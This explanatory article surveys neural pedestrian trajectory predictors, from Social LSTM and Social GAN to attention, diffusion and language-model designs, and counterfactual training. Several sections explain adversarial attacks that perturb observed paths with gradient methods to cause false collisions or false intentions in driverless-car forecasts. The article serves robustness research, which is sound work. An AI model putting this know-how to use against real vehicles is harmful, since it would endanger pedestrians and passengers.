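# Pedestrian trajectory prediction models and their vulnerability to adversarial manipulation

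## Predicting where people will walk, and what an attack on the prediction is

Pedestrian trajectory prediction means forecasting where people will walk over the next few seconds from their recently observed paths. Driverless cars and mobile robots depend on these forecasts to plan around where people will be. Most recent predictors, the models that make the forecasts, are neural networks trained on recordings of real crowds, and many of them model how people react to one another. Since 2021, several research groups have found that small, deliberate changes to the observed paths can make these networks produce badly wrong forecasts.

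### The task

Suppose a woman is walking east along a pavement, a man is walking towards her, and a second man is following three metres behind her. A camera records each person's position every 0.4 seconds. *Social GAN* (Gupta, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) and much later work on pedestrians give the predictor eight positions for each person (3.2 seconds of walking) and have it predict the next twelve (4.8 seconds). For three people, the predictor receives 24 positions and outputs 36. At an ordinary walking speed of 1.34 metres per second, the woman covers about half a metre between recorded positions and 6.4 metres over the whole forecast, which is most of the width of a two-lane street.

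Let X = (X¹, …, Xⁿ) be the observed paths of the n people in a scene, f the predictor, and Y = f(X) the forecasts, one path per person. Let Y* be the paths those people then took. The target is the person whose forecast we are studying, and everyone else in the scene is a neighbour. Because f uses all the observed paths together, the woman's forecast depends partly on the oncoming man's last three seconds of walking. Interaction models are designed to capture this influence, but it also means that an error in one person's observed path can spread to other people's forecasts.

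The same past movements can lead to different future paths. The woman and the oncoming man may pass each other on the left or on the right, and their first eight positions may not determine which. Gupta and colleagues point out that a network trained to minimise the distance between its prediction and the recorded path tends to predict the average of the possible paths. Here the average would take the woman straight towards the man. Many predictors therefore produce several different forecasts for the same scene, which is called multimodal prediction.

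### From detection to the car's plan

*A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* (Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2024) describes the predictor as a middle stage in a longer process. Cameras and lidar (a laser scanner) supply raw data, and a tracker follows each road user from one moment to the next and assembles the positions into a path. The predictor extends these paths. A planner then chooses the car's own route and speed, and an error at any earlier stage passes down to it.

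A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows that prediction can fail without an attacker, even after detection has succeeded. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the driving system of an Uber test car first detected a woman pushing a bicycle across the road 5.6 seconds before impact. The system classified her first as a vehicle and later also as an unknown object and a bicyclist. It tracked her until the crash but did not correctly predict her path or slow the car. When it determined that a collision was imminent, 1.2 seconds remained. Other contributing failures included a distracted safety operator and a design that did not allow emergency braking just to make a crash less severe.

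Deliberate manipulation can have similar effects, at least in simulation. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, studied an attacker who drives alongside a driverless car and departs from a normal path by at most half a metre. The forecast's average leftward error rose from 0.18 to 1.27 metres, so a car driving straight appeared to be changing lanes. Under the planning rules of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, the driverless car would brake at up to 12 metres per second squared, which exceeds the software's limit for normal driving and risks a rear-end collision. Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *AdvDO*, also found that attacked forecasts could send a simulated car off the road or into other vehicles.

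Both of these studies attacked forecasts of vehicles. Saadatnejad, Bahari and colleagues (2021) made the first comparable attack on pedestrian forecasts in *Are socially-aware trajectory prediction models really socially-aware?*, but they measured only the forecasts, with no planner downstream. In addition, many pedestrian prediction models include only pedestrians. Golchoubian, Ghafurian and colleagues (2023) argue in *Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Pedestrian-Vehicle Mixed Environments* that such models are hardly usable in a driverless car because they leave out the car's effect on the walker.

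### Scoring a forecast

Most papers measure forecast error with two distances. Average displacement error (ADE) is the distance between the forecast and true positions, averaged over all forecast steps. Final displacement error (FDE) is that distance at the last step. If a forecast for the woman is off by 0.1 metres at the first step, 0.2 at the second, and so on up to 1.2 metres at the twelfth, its ADE is 0.65 metres and its FDE is 1.2 metres.

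Evaluators usually score predictors that draw several forecasts by best-of-20. They sample 20 forecasts for the same scene and score only the one closest to the true path. Suppose 19 forecasts send the woman to the left of the oncoming man and end about 2 metres from where she really went, while one sends her to the right and ends 0.3 metres away. The best-of-20 FDE is 0.3 metres. This method does not penalize a model for also forecasting paths the person did not take, but it has weaknesses, as do ADE and FDE.

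None of these distances measures whether two forecast paths collide. For that, researchers report a collision rate, the share of test scenes in which the target's forecast path comes within a set distance of a neighbour. Saadatnejad and colleagues set the distance at 0.2 metres. Suppose the forecast for the fifth step puts the woman at (3.0, 1.0) and the oncoming man at (3.1, 1.1), in metres. They are 14 centimetres apart, so the scene counts as a collision. If 14 scenes in a test set of 200 count as collisions, the collision rate is 7%.

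The collision count can depend on whether the evaluator compares the target's forecast path with the neighbours' forecast paths or with the paths they actually took. *Human Trajectory Forecasting in Crowds* (Kothari, Kreiss and Alahi, 2020) distinguishes these two measures. If the man actually stood at (3.1, 1.6) at that fifth step, he was 61 centimetres from the woman's forecast position. The scene then has a collision by the forecast measure but, provided the other steps are clear, none by the true-path measure. Saadatnejad and colleagues count collisions between forecast paths.

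### The social force model

Before neural networks became the standard approach, researchers wrote rules by hand for how pedestrians move. The best-known example is the social force model. In *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, Helbing and Molnár (1995) proposed that pedestrians move as if pushed and pulled by forces, which represent their own motives.

One force drives each person towards a destination. If someone wants to walk at speed v⁰ in direction e and is moving at velocity v, the resulting acceleration is (v⁰e − v)/τ, where τ is the time the person takes to adjust. Helbing and Molnár drew desired speeds from a distribution with a mean of 1.34 metres per second and set τ to 0.5 seconds. A person standing still who wants to walk at the mean speed therefore initially accelerates at about 2.7 metres per second squared.

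Other people repel the walker, and the repulsion grows exponentially as the gap closes. With the constants that Helbing and Molnár chose, a stationary person straight ahead repels the walker with an acceleration of about 0.25 metres per second squared at 1 metre and about 2.6 at 30 centimetres. Around a moving person, the zone of repulsion stretches into an ellipse along the direction of travel, which leaves room for the next step. Walls also repel the walker, while friends and shop windows can attract, with a pull that fades over time. Influences from outside a 200-degree field of view count for half as much. The model adds up all the forces and includes a random term for the irregularity of human behaviour.

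The model is simple, but it reproduces patterns seen in real crowds. In Helbing and Molnár's simulations, people walking in the same direction formed lanes, and two groups meeting at a narrow door took turns passing through, even though the model has no rules for lanes or turn-taking.

The model is a useful comparison because it has an explicit rule for avoidance, which neural predictors usually lack. Kothari and colleagues observe that developers train these networks to reduce displacement error, and the networks have to learn avoidance from the examples. Hand-written rules handle complex interactions poorly, and networks are now more accurate.

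### Perturbations and budgets

An adversarial attack makes small, deliberate changes to a model's input so that its output is wrong. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classes this as an evasion attack, which alters the data a trained model receives in use but not the model itself. In a poisoning attack, the adversary tampers with the model's training.

An attack on a pedestrian predictor alters the observed positions. Saadatnejad and colleagues add a perturbation R to the target's observed path and leave the neighbours' paths unchanged, so the predictor receives (X¹ + R, X², …, Xⁿ). With eight observed steps, R is a list of eight small displacements. The budget, ε, limits how far any one position may move.

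An attack result can only be interpreted alongside its budget, the limit on how much the attacker may change the input. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, a study of image classifiers, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) start by specifying the allowed perturbations, since a model can only be robust to particular ones. For images, the change is usually meant to be too small for a person to notice. Paths need a different standard. Saadatnejad and colleagues chose 0.2 metres because good systems for locating people make errors of about that size anyway. Zhang and colleagues allowed cars 1 metre, which is how far a car 1.7 metres wide can shift from the centre of a 3.7-metre lane without leaving it.

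### What counts as a wrong forecast

An image classifier picks one label from a fixed list, so an attack succeeds if a tiny change to a picture of a cat changes the label even though the picture still shows a cat. Success is harder to define for a trajectory predictor, which performs regression, meaning it outputs numbers on a continuous scale. Almost any change to the input will move the forecast by a few millimetres, which isn't a failure in itself. There is also no single right answer to compare the forecast with, because several futures may be reasonable. Researchers therefore have to decide what the attacker wants and what counts as success, and they have mostly worked with three goals.

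In the simplest case, the attacker aims for a large error, trying to push ADE or FDE past some threshold. But neither measure depends on the direction of the error. A forecast that is 1 metre too far left at every step has the same ADE as one that is 1 metre too far back, though a planner might swerve for one and not the other.

In a false-collision attack, the attacker tries to bring the target's forecast within the set distance of a neighbour's at some step. The attacker can pursue this goal without knowing the true future, because people very rarely walk into each other and a forecast in which they do is suspect whatever happened next.

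A false intention is a forecast error that makes the target appear to be about to do something else. Zhang and colleagues measure it by taking only the part of the error that points in a chosen direction (left, right, forwards or backwards) and averaging it over the forecast. On the leftward measure, a forecast that is 1 metre too far left scores 1 metre, and one that only lags behind the target scores zero. They take 1.85 metres, half a lane, as the point at which a car's behaviour is likely to change. *DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also separates false intentions from loss of accuracy. Both papers deal with vehicles. The pedestrian equivalent would be a forecast that turns into the road when the person is walking along the kerb.

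### How an attacker finds the perturbation

Attacks differ in how much access to the model they need. A white-box attack uses the model's internals, especially its gradients, which describe how a small change in each input affects the output. A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs. NIST regards black-box attacks as the more practical threat and white-box attacks mainly as a way to test a system against the worst case. Li and colleagues' method needs only a yes-or-no answer on whether an altered path has achieved the attack's goal.

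The standard white-box method is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker first writes the goal as a single number L that grows as the attack gets closer to success. For a false collision, L could be minus the distance between two forecast positions. Each round then updates the perturbation:

R ← Π(R + α · sign(∇L))

Here ∇L is the gradient of L with respect to the observed coordinates, and α is the step size. The attacker shifts every coordinate in the direction that raises L, and the projection Π moves any position that exceeds the budget back to the limit. With a budget of 20 centimetres, for example, a position shifted 23 centimetres from its starting point returns to the 20-centimetre limit. The attacker then runs the predictor on the new path, recomputes the gradient and repeats. Saadatnejad and colleagues used a variant of this procedure with at most 100 rounds, stopping as soon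 as a collision appeared in the forecast. The more recent *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) uses a version that also keeps the altered motion physically possible.

PGD can fail to find a harmful perturbation even when one exists. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times around each of five images and found that it kept arriving at similar values of L, which led them to conjecture that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. This evidence comes from image classifiers and may not carry over to trajectory predictors. Mądry and colleagues also used PGD as the basis for a defence called adversarial training, in which developers train the model on attacked inputs so that it learns to resist them.

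An attacker without access to a model may still succeed by transfer, computing a perturbation on one model and using it against another. Saadatnejad and colleagues found that perturbations built for one neural predictor often produced collisions in others. But the social force model's collision rate rose only from zero to at most 1.3%, which they attribute to its explicit avoidance rule. They did not optimise a perturbation against the social force model itself, however, so its worst-case collision rate may be higher.

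### Attack and noise

An attack affects a predictor quite differently from the errors that real trackers make. Saadatnejad and colleagues compared random noise with their attack on D-Pool, a neural predictor that combines information about the neighbours' relative positions and velocities. With undisturbed inputs, D-Pool predicted a collision in 7.3% of scenes. Random noise that displaced each observed position by about 20 centimetres on average raised the figure to 17.6%. The attack raised it to 88.0%, with an average displacement of about 4 centimetres.

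So the attack did far more damage with a fifth of the displacement. Random errors point in all directions and partly cancel, whereas an attacker chooses the displacements together so that they all push the forecast the same way. A model that has passed a test with random noise may therefore still be easy to attack. The noise result is also worrying, because ordinary tracking error of that size more than doubled the collision rate. Noise can also hinder an attacker who has to walk the altered path in front of a real camera, since a tracking error of 20 centimetres may hide a 4-centimetre adjustment.

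## How social pooling and Social GAN model interaction

The social force model uses a hand-written rule for how strongly each neighbour repels the target. A neural predictor learns that influence from recordings, but it still needs a way to pass information between people. The number of neighbours changes from scene to scene, while most network layers need an input of fixed length. Social LSTM and Social GAN, two early designs that later papers still use as baselines, solve this by pooling, which compresses the information about all the neighbours into one fixed-length vector. They then combine this vector with the target's own history. The pooling method determines which neighbours can affect a forecast, and how strongly.

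### Social LSTM

*Social LSTM* (Alahi, Goel and colleagues, 2016) gives each person in the scene a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type of recurrent network. Each LSTM reads the person's path one position at a time, and after each position it updates its hidden state, here a vector of 128 numbers that summarises the path so far. All the LSTMs share the same weights, so the number of parameters does not grow with the number of people.

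Separate LSTMs carry no information about one another's paths, so Alahi and colleagues linked them with a social pooling layer. At every time step, this layer places a square grid around the target and adds up the hidden states of the neighbours in each cell:

Hᵢ(m, n) = Σⱼ 1ₘₙ[xⱼ − xᵢ, yⱼ − yᵢ] · hⱼ

The indicator 1ₘₙ equals 1 if neighbour j's position relative to target i falls in cell (m, n), and 0 otherwise. The vector hⱼ is the neighbour's hidden state from the previous step.

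For the woman walking east, a simplified example uses hidden states of only two numbers. The oncoming man has the state (0.4, −0.1), and a friend beside him has (0.2, 0.3). If both stand in the same cell, that cell holds the sum of their states, (0.6, 0.2). The man behind her is in a different cell, which holds only his state. The grid therefore preserves roughly where people are but merges people who share a cell. One person with the state (0.6, 0.2) would produce the same entry as the two friends.

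One learned layer turns the whole grid into a shorter vector, aᵢ, and another turns the target's current coordinates into a vector, eᵢ. The target's LSTM combines both with its previous hidden state:

hᵢᵗ = LSTM(hᵢᵗ⁻¹, eᵢᵗ, aᵢᵗ)

A final layer uses the hidden state to compute five numbers that describe a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution over the person's next position. Training raises the probability of the recorded positions under these distributions. Because the hidden states feed into one another, training computes its adjustments through all the LSTMs in a scene at once.

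The observed positions end after the eighth, so the model uses its own predictions as the next inputs, both for the target's coordinates and for the neighbours' places in the grid. If its first predicted position for the oncoming man is wrong, the error can affect the woman's forecast one step later.

A neighbour outside the grid has no direct effect on the target, though he can influence someone inside it, who then influences the target at a later step. Every neighbour inside the grid contributes, and the target's input varies smoothly with each neighbour's hidden state. But if the oncoming man moves one centimetre across a cell boundary, the input to the woman's LSTM jumps, because all 128 numbers in his hidden state move to the next cell, where the model multiplies them by different weights.

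Alahi and colleagues also tried a simpler version in which each cell records only whether neighbours are present, and it did almost as well. Across five recorded scenes, an LSTM without pooling had an ADE of 0.44 metres and an FDE of 0.98 metres. The simpler version scored 0.28 and 0.64, and the full model 0.27 and 0.61. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from the neighbours' locations rather than the summaries of how they had been walking, although the full model had a clearer advantage in the more crowded scenes.

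The paper's abstract reports a gain of more than 42% over earlier forecasting methods. The averages show less improvement over the social force model: ADE fell 31%, from 0.39 to 0.27 metres, and FDE was practically the same (0.60 and 0.61).

### Social GAN

Social GAN changes both the pooling and the output. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator produces artificial examples, and the discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. "Adversarial" here refers to the training method, not to an attack.

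The generator starts with an encoder, again one LSTM per person with shared weights, which reads the eight observed positions. A pooling module then combines information about the neighbours. For each neighbour j, it joins his position relative to the target to his hidden state and passes the result through a small network, g, to obtain a feature vector. It then takes the largest value of each feature across all the neighbours:

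Pᵢ = maxⱼ g(xⱼ − xᵢ, hⱼ)

Another layer combines this pooled vector with the target's own hidden state. The generator appends a list of random numbers, z, and the decoder, another LSTM, turns the result into a path. New random numbers give a different path for the same scene, so the model's predictions are multimodal.

The discriminator takes a complete path, the observed part plus either the recorded future or a generated one, and scores how real it looks. The generator learns to produce paths that the discriminator scores as real. Gupta and colleagues hoped the discriminator would learn social rules and reject paths that break them. As they describe it, however, its input is one person's path at a time, so a path that runs into someone else can look normal.

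Max pooling removes the grid and the limit on distance. It includes everyone in the scene, even people the target pedestrian cannot see. In one of Gupta and colleagues' examples, the model predicted that a walker would step aside for a faster person approaching from behind. They note that real pedestrians decide based on a limited field of view, whereas the model has everyone's position.

Social GAN is also faster than Social LSTM, mainly because it does not pool at every step. It made a 12-step forecast in 0.15 seconds, while Social LSTM took 2.61 seconds.

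### Working the maximum by hand

Suppose the woman has three neighbours: the oncoming man, the man behind her and a runner farther away. The small network has turned each neighbour into a vector of four features. The numbers here are invented, and real vectors are longer.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming man | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Man behind | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
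| Runner | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| **Pooled vector** | **0.9** | **0.6** | **0.5** | **0.4** |

Each number in the pooled vector comes from a single person. The oncoming man supplies features 1 and 3, and the man behind supplies 2 and 4. The runner supplies none, so the woman's forecast would be the same without him.

Suppose the runner changes course and his features become (0.5, 0.59, 0.49, 0.3). All four have risen, but none exceeds the current maximum, so the pooled vector is still (0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4). If he turns further and his second feature reaches 0.8, the pooled vector becomes (0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4). As long as his second feature stays the highest, any further change in it changes the second entry of the pooled vector by the same amount. The man behind no longer affects that entry, but he still supplies the fourth.

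When one feature overtakes another, the pooled value changes continuously because the two are equal at that moment, but its sensitivity to the overtaking feature switches from zero to full. The pooled value itself jumps when someone enters or leaves the scene. If the tracker loses the oncoming man, the first pooled feature drops from 0.9 to 0.3 and the third from 0.5 to 0.4.

### The variety loss

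A generator with random inputs doesn't automatically produce varied paths. Gupta and colleagues found that their first version gave very similar forecasts whatever the random numbers were. Their remedy was the variety loss. For each person, the generator draws k forecasts, and the loss is the distance from the recorded path to the nearest one:

L = minₖ ‖Y − Ŷₖ‖

Suppose the woman in the recording passes the oncoming man on the right, and three sampled forecasts lie 0.3, 1.4 and 2.1 metres from her recorded path. The loss is 0.3, the distance of the closest forecast, so training on it improves only that forecast. The network therefore no longer benefits from predicting the average path. It can forecast a path on each side of the man, and only the one closer to her recorded path counts toward the loss.

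The drawback is that the other forecasts don't affect the loss. The second could run straight through the oncoming man, and the loss would still be 0.3. Only the discriminator can penalize these other samples. The variety loss also closely matches the best-of-20 score, so a model trained with it is optimized for nearly the same measure used to evaluate it.

### What pooling bought in accuracy

Gupta and colleagues trained an LSTM without pooling, a Social LSTM and several versions of their own model on the same five scenes. These are the average errors in metres over the 12 forecast steps:

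| Model | Pooling | Forecasts drawn | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | none | 1 | 0.70 | 1.52 |
| Social LSTM | sum by grid cell | 1 | 0.72 | 1.54 |
| Social GAN without variety loss | none | 1 | 0.74 | 1.54 |
| Social GAN without variety loss | none | 20 | 0.67 | 1.41 |
| Social GAN with variety loss | none | 20 | 0.58 | 1.18 |
| Social GAN with variety loss | maximum | 20 | 0.61 | 1.21 |

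Social GAN's headline average displacement error (ADE) of 0.58 metres is for the best of 20 forecasts, while Social LSTM's 0.72 is for a single forecast. With one forecast each, Social GAN was slightly worse than the plain LSTM. Scoring the best of 20 forecasts lowered its ADE by 7 centimetres, and the variety loss lowered it by another 9. Adding social pooling then raised the error by 3 centimetres, so the best-scoring version of Social GAN is the one without it.

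The effect of pooling varied between scenes, which the average does not show. Pooling reduced the ADE at HOTEL from 0.72 to 0.67 metres but raised it at UNIV from 0.60 to 0.76 metres. UNIV belongs to the more crowded of the two datasets, where information about neighbours should be most useful.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that pooling made the scores slightly worse, but defend it using four artificial encounters, such as two people meeting head-on. They drew 300 forecasts for each encounter. People gave way to one another in the forecasts made with pooling, while the head-on pair collided in those made without it. This is reasonable evidence that the pooled vector carries useful information, but four encounters chosen by the developers cannot show how often the model avoids collisions in general.

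Social LSTM's reported accuracy is also in doubt. Its ADE was 0.27 metres in the original paper but 0.72 metres in Gupta and colleagues' re-run, where it did not beat an LSTM without pooling. They say they tried their best to reproduce the original results, and suggest that the gap may come from synthetic training data, which only the original paper used.

To isolate the effect of pooling, Kothari and colleagues kept the rest of the network the same and tested it on scenes chosen for their interactions. Summing hidden states in a grid reduced the rate of collisions between forecast paths from 13.6% to 6.7%, while taking the maximum reduced it only to 12.6%. They attribute the smaller reduction to the maximum mixing up the neighbours' features. In the example above, the pooled vector (0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4) combines two men's features without recording which belong to whom.

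### Velocities, graphs and attention

Later designs mostly keep the same overall structure but change the information shared between people. Directional pooling, the method behind the D-Pool predictor, returns to a grid but fills each cell with the neighbour's velocity relative to the target. If the woman walks east at 1.34 metres per second and the oncoming man walks west at the same speed, his cell holds a relative velocity of 2.68 metres per second towards her. If he were in the same place but walking east at her speed, the relative velocity would be zero. She would need to avoid him in the first case but could follow him in the second.

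Kothari and colleagues, who proposed the method, doubted that a network would reliably learn to extract this information from hidden states. In their tests, directional pooling gave fewer forecast collisions than Social LSTM's grid, but its displacement error was slightly larger. It also needs two numbers per cell instead of 128. Their other design keeps neighbours' features separate by placing those of the four nearest people side by side, so a fifth person has no effect until he becomes one of the nearest four.

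Mohamed, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *Social-STGCNN*, replaced pooling with a graph. Each person is a node, and each link between two people is weighted by 1 divided by the distance between them in metres. At each time step, the network mixes each person's features with the others' in proportion to the scaled weights. A second set of layers then works along the time axis and produces all 12 future steps at once.

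Each person's link to themselves has a weight of 1. If only the man and the woman are present and they are 4 metres apart, the woman's new features are 80% her own and 20% his. At 1 metre the split is equal, and at 20 centimetres 83% comes from him. A small error in the position of someone very close can therefore change the mixture considerably.

The choice of distance weights can have surprisingly little effect on a learned model's performance, at least by the usual scores. Mohamed and colleagues obtained a best-of-20 ADE of 0.44 metres with inverse-distance weights, 0.49 with equal weights, and 0.48 with weights that, counterintuitively, gave distant people more influence.

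In attention, by contrast, the network learns the weights. It computes a score, sⱼ, for how relevant neighbour j is to the target and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1:

wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

The target pedestrian receives the sum of the neighbours' features, each multiplied by its attention weight. An early example, *Social Attention* (2017), represents each pair of people by their relative direction and distance and follows how these change over time. Kothari and colleagues show that graph networks of this kind are equivalent to pooling with attention weights.

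If the oncoming man, the man behind and the runner score 2, 1 and 0, their shares are 67%, 24% and 9%. All three affect the forecast, unlike with the maximum. But raising one share lowers the others. If the runner's score rises to 2, he and the oncoming man have 42% each and the man behind has 16%. The oncoming man's share has fallen by more than a third, although his behaviour hasn't changed.

### The leading designs in 2025 and 2026

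Models now usually use attention to represent interaction between pedestrians. *Social-Mamba* (Luan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the transformer, a network built mainly from attention layers, as the dominant design for trajectory forecasting. A transformer can relate every person to every other, but the computation required grows with the square of the number of people. Much recent research tries to reduce it.

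*ART* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2026) prunes the target's neighbours. Its transformer ranks them by weight, keeps the smallest group that accounts for 75% of the total, and sets the other weights to zero. With shares of 67%, 24% and 9%, the first two people stay and the runner is dropped. This brings back the kind of threshold that attention had removed, because a small change in the weights can add or remove a neighbour. Pruning improved accuracy slightly. Replacing the learned weights with random ones raised the model's ADE only from 0.20 to 0.23 metres, so here too the usual score depends little on which neighbours the model emphasises.

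Luan and colleagues use a state-space model, a kind of recurrent network whose computation grows linearly with input length. It includes only neighbours within a set radius, such as 10 metres, inserts the target's current state into each neighbour's sequence, and processes the sequences in both directions. The model in *Three-Step Hierarchical Transformer for Multi-Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction* (2026) first extends each person's path separately, then accounts for interaction by using attention across people to correct the results.

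Diffusion models have largely replaced GANs for producing varied forecasts. During training, developers add random noise to recorded future paths, and a network learns to remove it. To make a forecast, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in steps until a path remains. *Intention-Aware Diffusion Model for Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses an encoder to summarise the observed paths, including the interactions between people. The model uses that summary to guide every denoising step and to estimate where the target is heading. Neighbours influence the forecast only through this summary, so a change in the encoder's output affects the whole process.

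A related method, flow matching, learns a direct route from noise to a path. *MoFlow* (2025) uses it with a transformer encoder that models time and interaction together. *TIGFlow-GRPO* (2026) combines it with graph attention that accounts for people's field of view, then adds a second round of training with rewards.

Language models are the newest family. *Trajectory Prediction Meets Large Language Models*, a survey by Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), covers their use in predicting trajectories directly, interpreting scenes, generating data and explaining forecasts. *Revisiting Numerical Forecasting Models for Language-Based Trajectory Prediction*, by Lee, Bae and Jeon (2026), builds on a language model that writes coordinates as text. That model learns about other people by training on side tasks about groups and collisions as well as on paths.

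Lee and colleagues then refined this model with reinforcement learning. The reward was higher for forecasts close to the recorded path and to the predictions of five conventional models, including Social-STGCNN. The conventional models run only before this training, but some of what they learned about interaction passes into the language model. The refinement lowered its ADE from 0.22 to 0.20 metres and reduced its collision rate.

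On the five scenes that Social GAN used, the leading models perform almost equally well. Under best-of-20, Liu and colleagues report an ADE of 0.19 and an FDE of 0.31 metres, Lee and colleagues 0.20 and 0.29, and Li, Chang and colleagues 0.20 and 0.32. Differences this small mean little, because published results for the same model can differ by more. For example, Social GAN has an ADE of 0.61 in Liu and colleagues' comparison and 0.53 in Lee and colleagues'.

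Current models are much more accurate than Social GAN, but many still use its variety loss without the GAN. This loss counts only the forecast closest to the true path and ignores the others. Luan and colleagues and Li, Chang and colleagues train their models this way, and Liu and colleagues do the same for predicted destinations.

### From a neighbour's path to the target's forecast

In all these designs, a neighbour can change the target's forecast only through the steps that combine information about people. In Social GAN the route has three parts. The neighbour's observed positions, Xⱼ, determine his features, gⱼ. The features enter the target's pooled vector, Pᵢ, and the decoder turns that vector into the forecast, Ŷᵢ. By the chain rule, the effect of a small change in his path is the product of three sensitivities:

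∂Ŷᵢ/∂Xⱼ = (∂Ŷᵢ/∂Pᵢ) · (∂Pᵢ/∂gⱼ) · (∂gⱼ/∂Xⱼ)

Suppose that moving the oncoming man's last position by 5 centimetres raises one of his features by 0.1, and that raising the same entry of the pooled vector by 0.1 shifts the end of the woman's forecast by 40 centimetres. His 5-centimetre move then shifts the end of her forecast by 40 centimetres if he supplies the maximum for that feature, and has no effect if someone else does.

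A white-box attacker can calculate this product exactly and search for the positions and directions that make it largest. The middle term depends on the design. With max pooling, it is 1 for the person who supplies the feature and 0 for everyone else, so the gradient doesn't show that the runner would matter if he moved a little further. With Social LSTM's grid, every neighbour inside it has some effect, but the gradient doesn't reflect the jumps at cell boundaries. With attention, the attacker can strengthen one neighbour's influence and thereby weaken another's.

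The attack by Saadatnejad and colleagues changes only the target's observed path, but it can also affect other people's forecasts because the target is their neighbour. Moving the woman changes her position relative to both men, and her altered features enter their pooled vectors. This can shift their forecasts, possibly towards hers. Neither Social LSTM nor Social GAN has a term in its training loss that limits how strongly one person's path can affect another's forecast.

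## Counterfactual reasoning in training

Some researchers have tried to improve interaction models by adding imagined events to their training. *Human Trajectory Prediction via Counterfactual Analysis* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses an imagined past for the target to make the forecast depend less on the surroundings. *Social NCE* (Liu, Yan and Alahi, 2020) uses imagined near-collisions to help the network account for neighbours.

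### Training in a street, testing in a square

The five scenes in the Social GAN comparison are together called ETH/UCY. Researchers usually train a predictor on four of them and test it on the fifth, which Chen and colleagues point out can be very different from the others. When the test scene is UNIV, a crowded public square, the training scenes are less crowded and include an ordinary street. People in the two settings also differ in how often they walk side by side, meet or gather.

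The part of the network that models interaction can overfit to the training scenes. If most people at a crossroads in the training data turn left, the network may learn to forecast a left turn at any crossroads, including one where most people turn right. It may also learn that people who are getting closer usually meet, and then get the forecast wrong for two friends who move closer and keep walking side by side. Chen and colleagues want the forecast to rely more on how the target pedestrian has been walking.

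### The causal graph and the intervention

A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its effects. Chen and colleagues draw one with three variables: the target's past path X, the future path Y, and the environment E, which covers the other people and the physical scene. X affects Y, and E affects both. For example, a busy crossing influences both how the target has been walking and where they go next. E is therefore a confounder, a common cause that can make X and Y vary together even when X has no effect on Y.

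The do-operator, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal theory, represents an intervention. The expression do(X = x′) means setting X to x′, regardless of what would normally determine it, and leaving the other variables as they were. This differs from observing that X equals x′. If we see the woman standing still, there may well be a crowd in front of her, but if we set her speed to zero ourselves, her standing still is no evidence of a crowd.

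Chen and colleagues apply this idea by running the predictor f twice on each scene. The first run is the ordinary forecast. In the second, they replace the features of the target's past with x′ and keep the features of the environment. They then subtract the second forecast from the first:

Y_causal = f(X, E) − f(x′, E)

This difference is the model's output, and training minimises its squared distance from the true path, Y*. The two runs share all their weights.

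They tried three versions of x′: a vector of zeros, the average of all past features, and a vector of random numbers between −0.1 and 0.1, which is replaced by zeros at test time. They interpret the zeros as walking in a straight line at constant speed. But in Causal-STGAT, one of their two main models, the zeros replace a feature vector that an LSTM has already computed from the path, so they need not correspond to any real way of walking.

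### Does the difference measure a causal effect?

Suppose the woman ended up 1.0 metre to the left of her original line. The ordinary forecast is also 1.0 metre, and the counterfactual forecast, which uses the imagined past, is 0.3 metres. The model outputs the difference, 0.7 metres, so the loss is computed on an error of 0.3 metres even though the ordinary forecast was exactly right. If the counterfactual forecast stays at 0.3 metres, training raises the ordinary forecast to 1.3 metres. In practice, training can also lower the counterfactual forecast, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two forecasts.

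Chen and colleagues compare the difference with the woman's whole movement, which is hard to reconcile with a causal reading. If her surroundings really accounted for 0.3 metres of that movement, her past accounted for the other 0.7, and the difference was correct before training changed it. A loss designed to measure the effect of the past would compare the difference with 0.7 metres, but no recording contains that number, because nobody can observe the same woman in the same scene with a different past.

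The data do not determine the counterfactual forecast. Forecasts of 1.3 and 0.3 metres fit the true path perfectly, and so do forecasts of 6.0 and 5.0 metres, because each pair differs by 1.0 metre. Nothing in the loss requires the counterfactual forecast to equal the environment's bias, although *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), a survey, describes the method as treating a single counterfactual forecast as that bias.

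The difference is better described as a reparameterised predictor, meaning an ordinary function of X and E written in an unusual form. Its one built-in constraint is that the output must be zero when the target's features equal x′ exactly, which will rarely happen in a real scene. To see what the subtraction removes, split the ordinary forecast into three parts:

f(X, E) = a(X) + b(E) + c(X, E)

The term a depends only on the target's past, b only on the environment, and c on the two together. Subtracting f(x′, E) cancels b, so if the crowd adds 0.3 metres to everyone's forecast regardless of how they were walking, that contribution disappears. The c term generally remains. Avoidance is mostly part of c, because whether the woman needs to step aside depends on her own motion as well as the oncoming man's.

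The method may therefore still be useful as regularisation, which means steering a network towards solutions that carry over to new data. It discourages relying on location-specific patterns, such as everyone in one place going left, which are likely to fail elsewhere. The difference also measures how much the network's forecast changes when x′ replaces the past features, but it does not show how pedestrians would behave.

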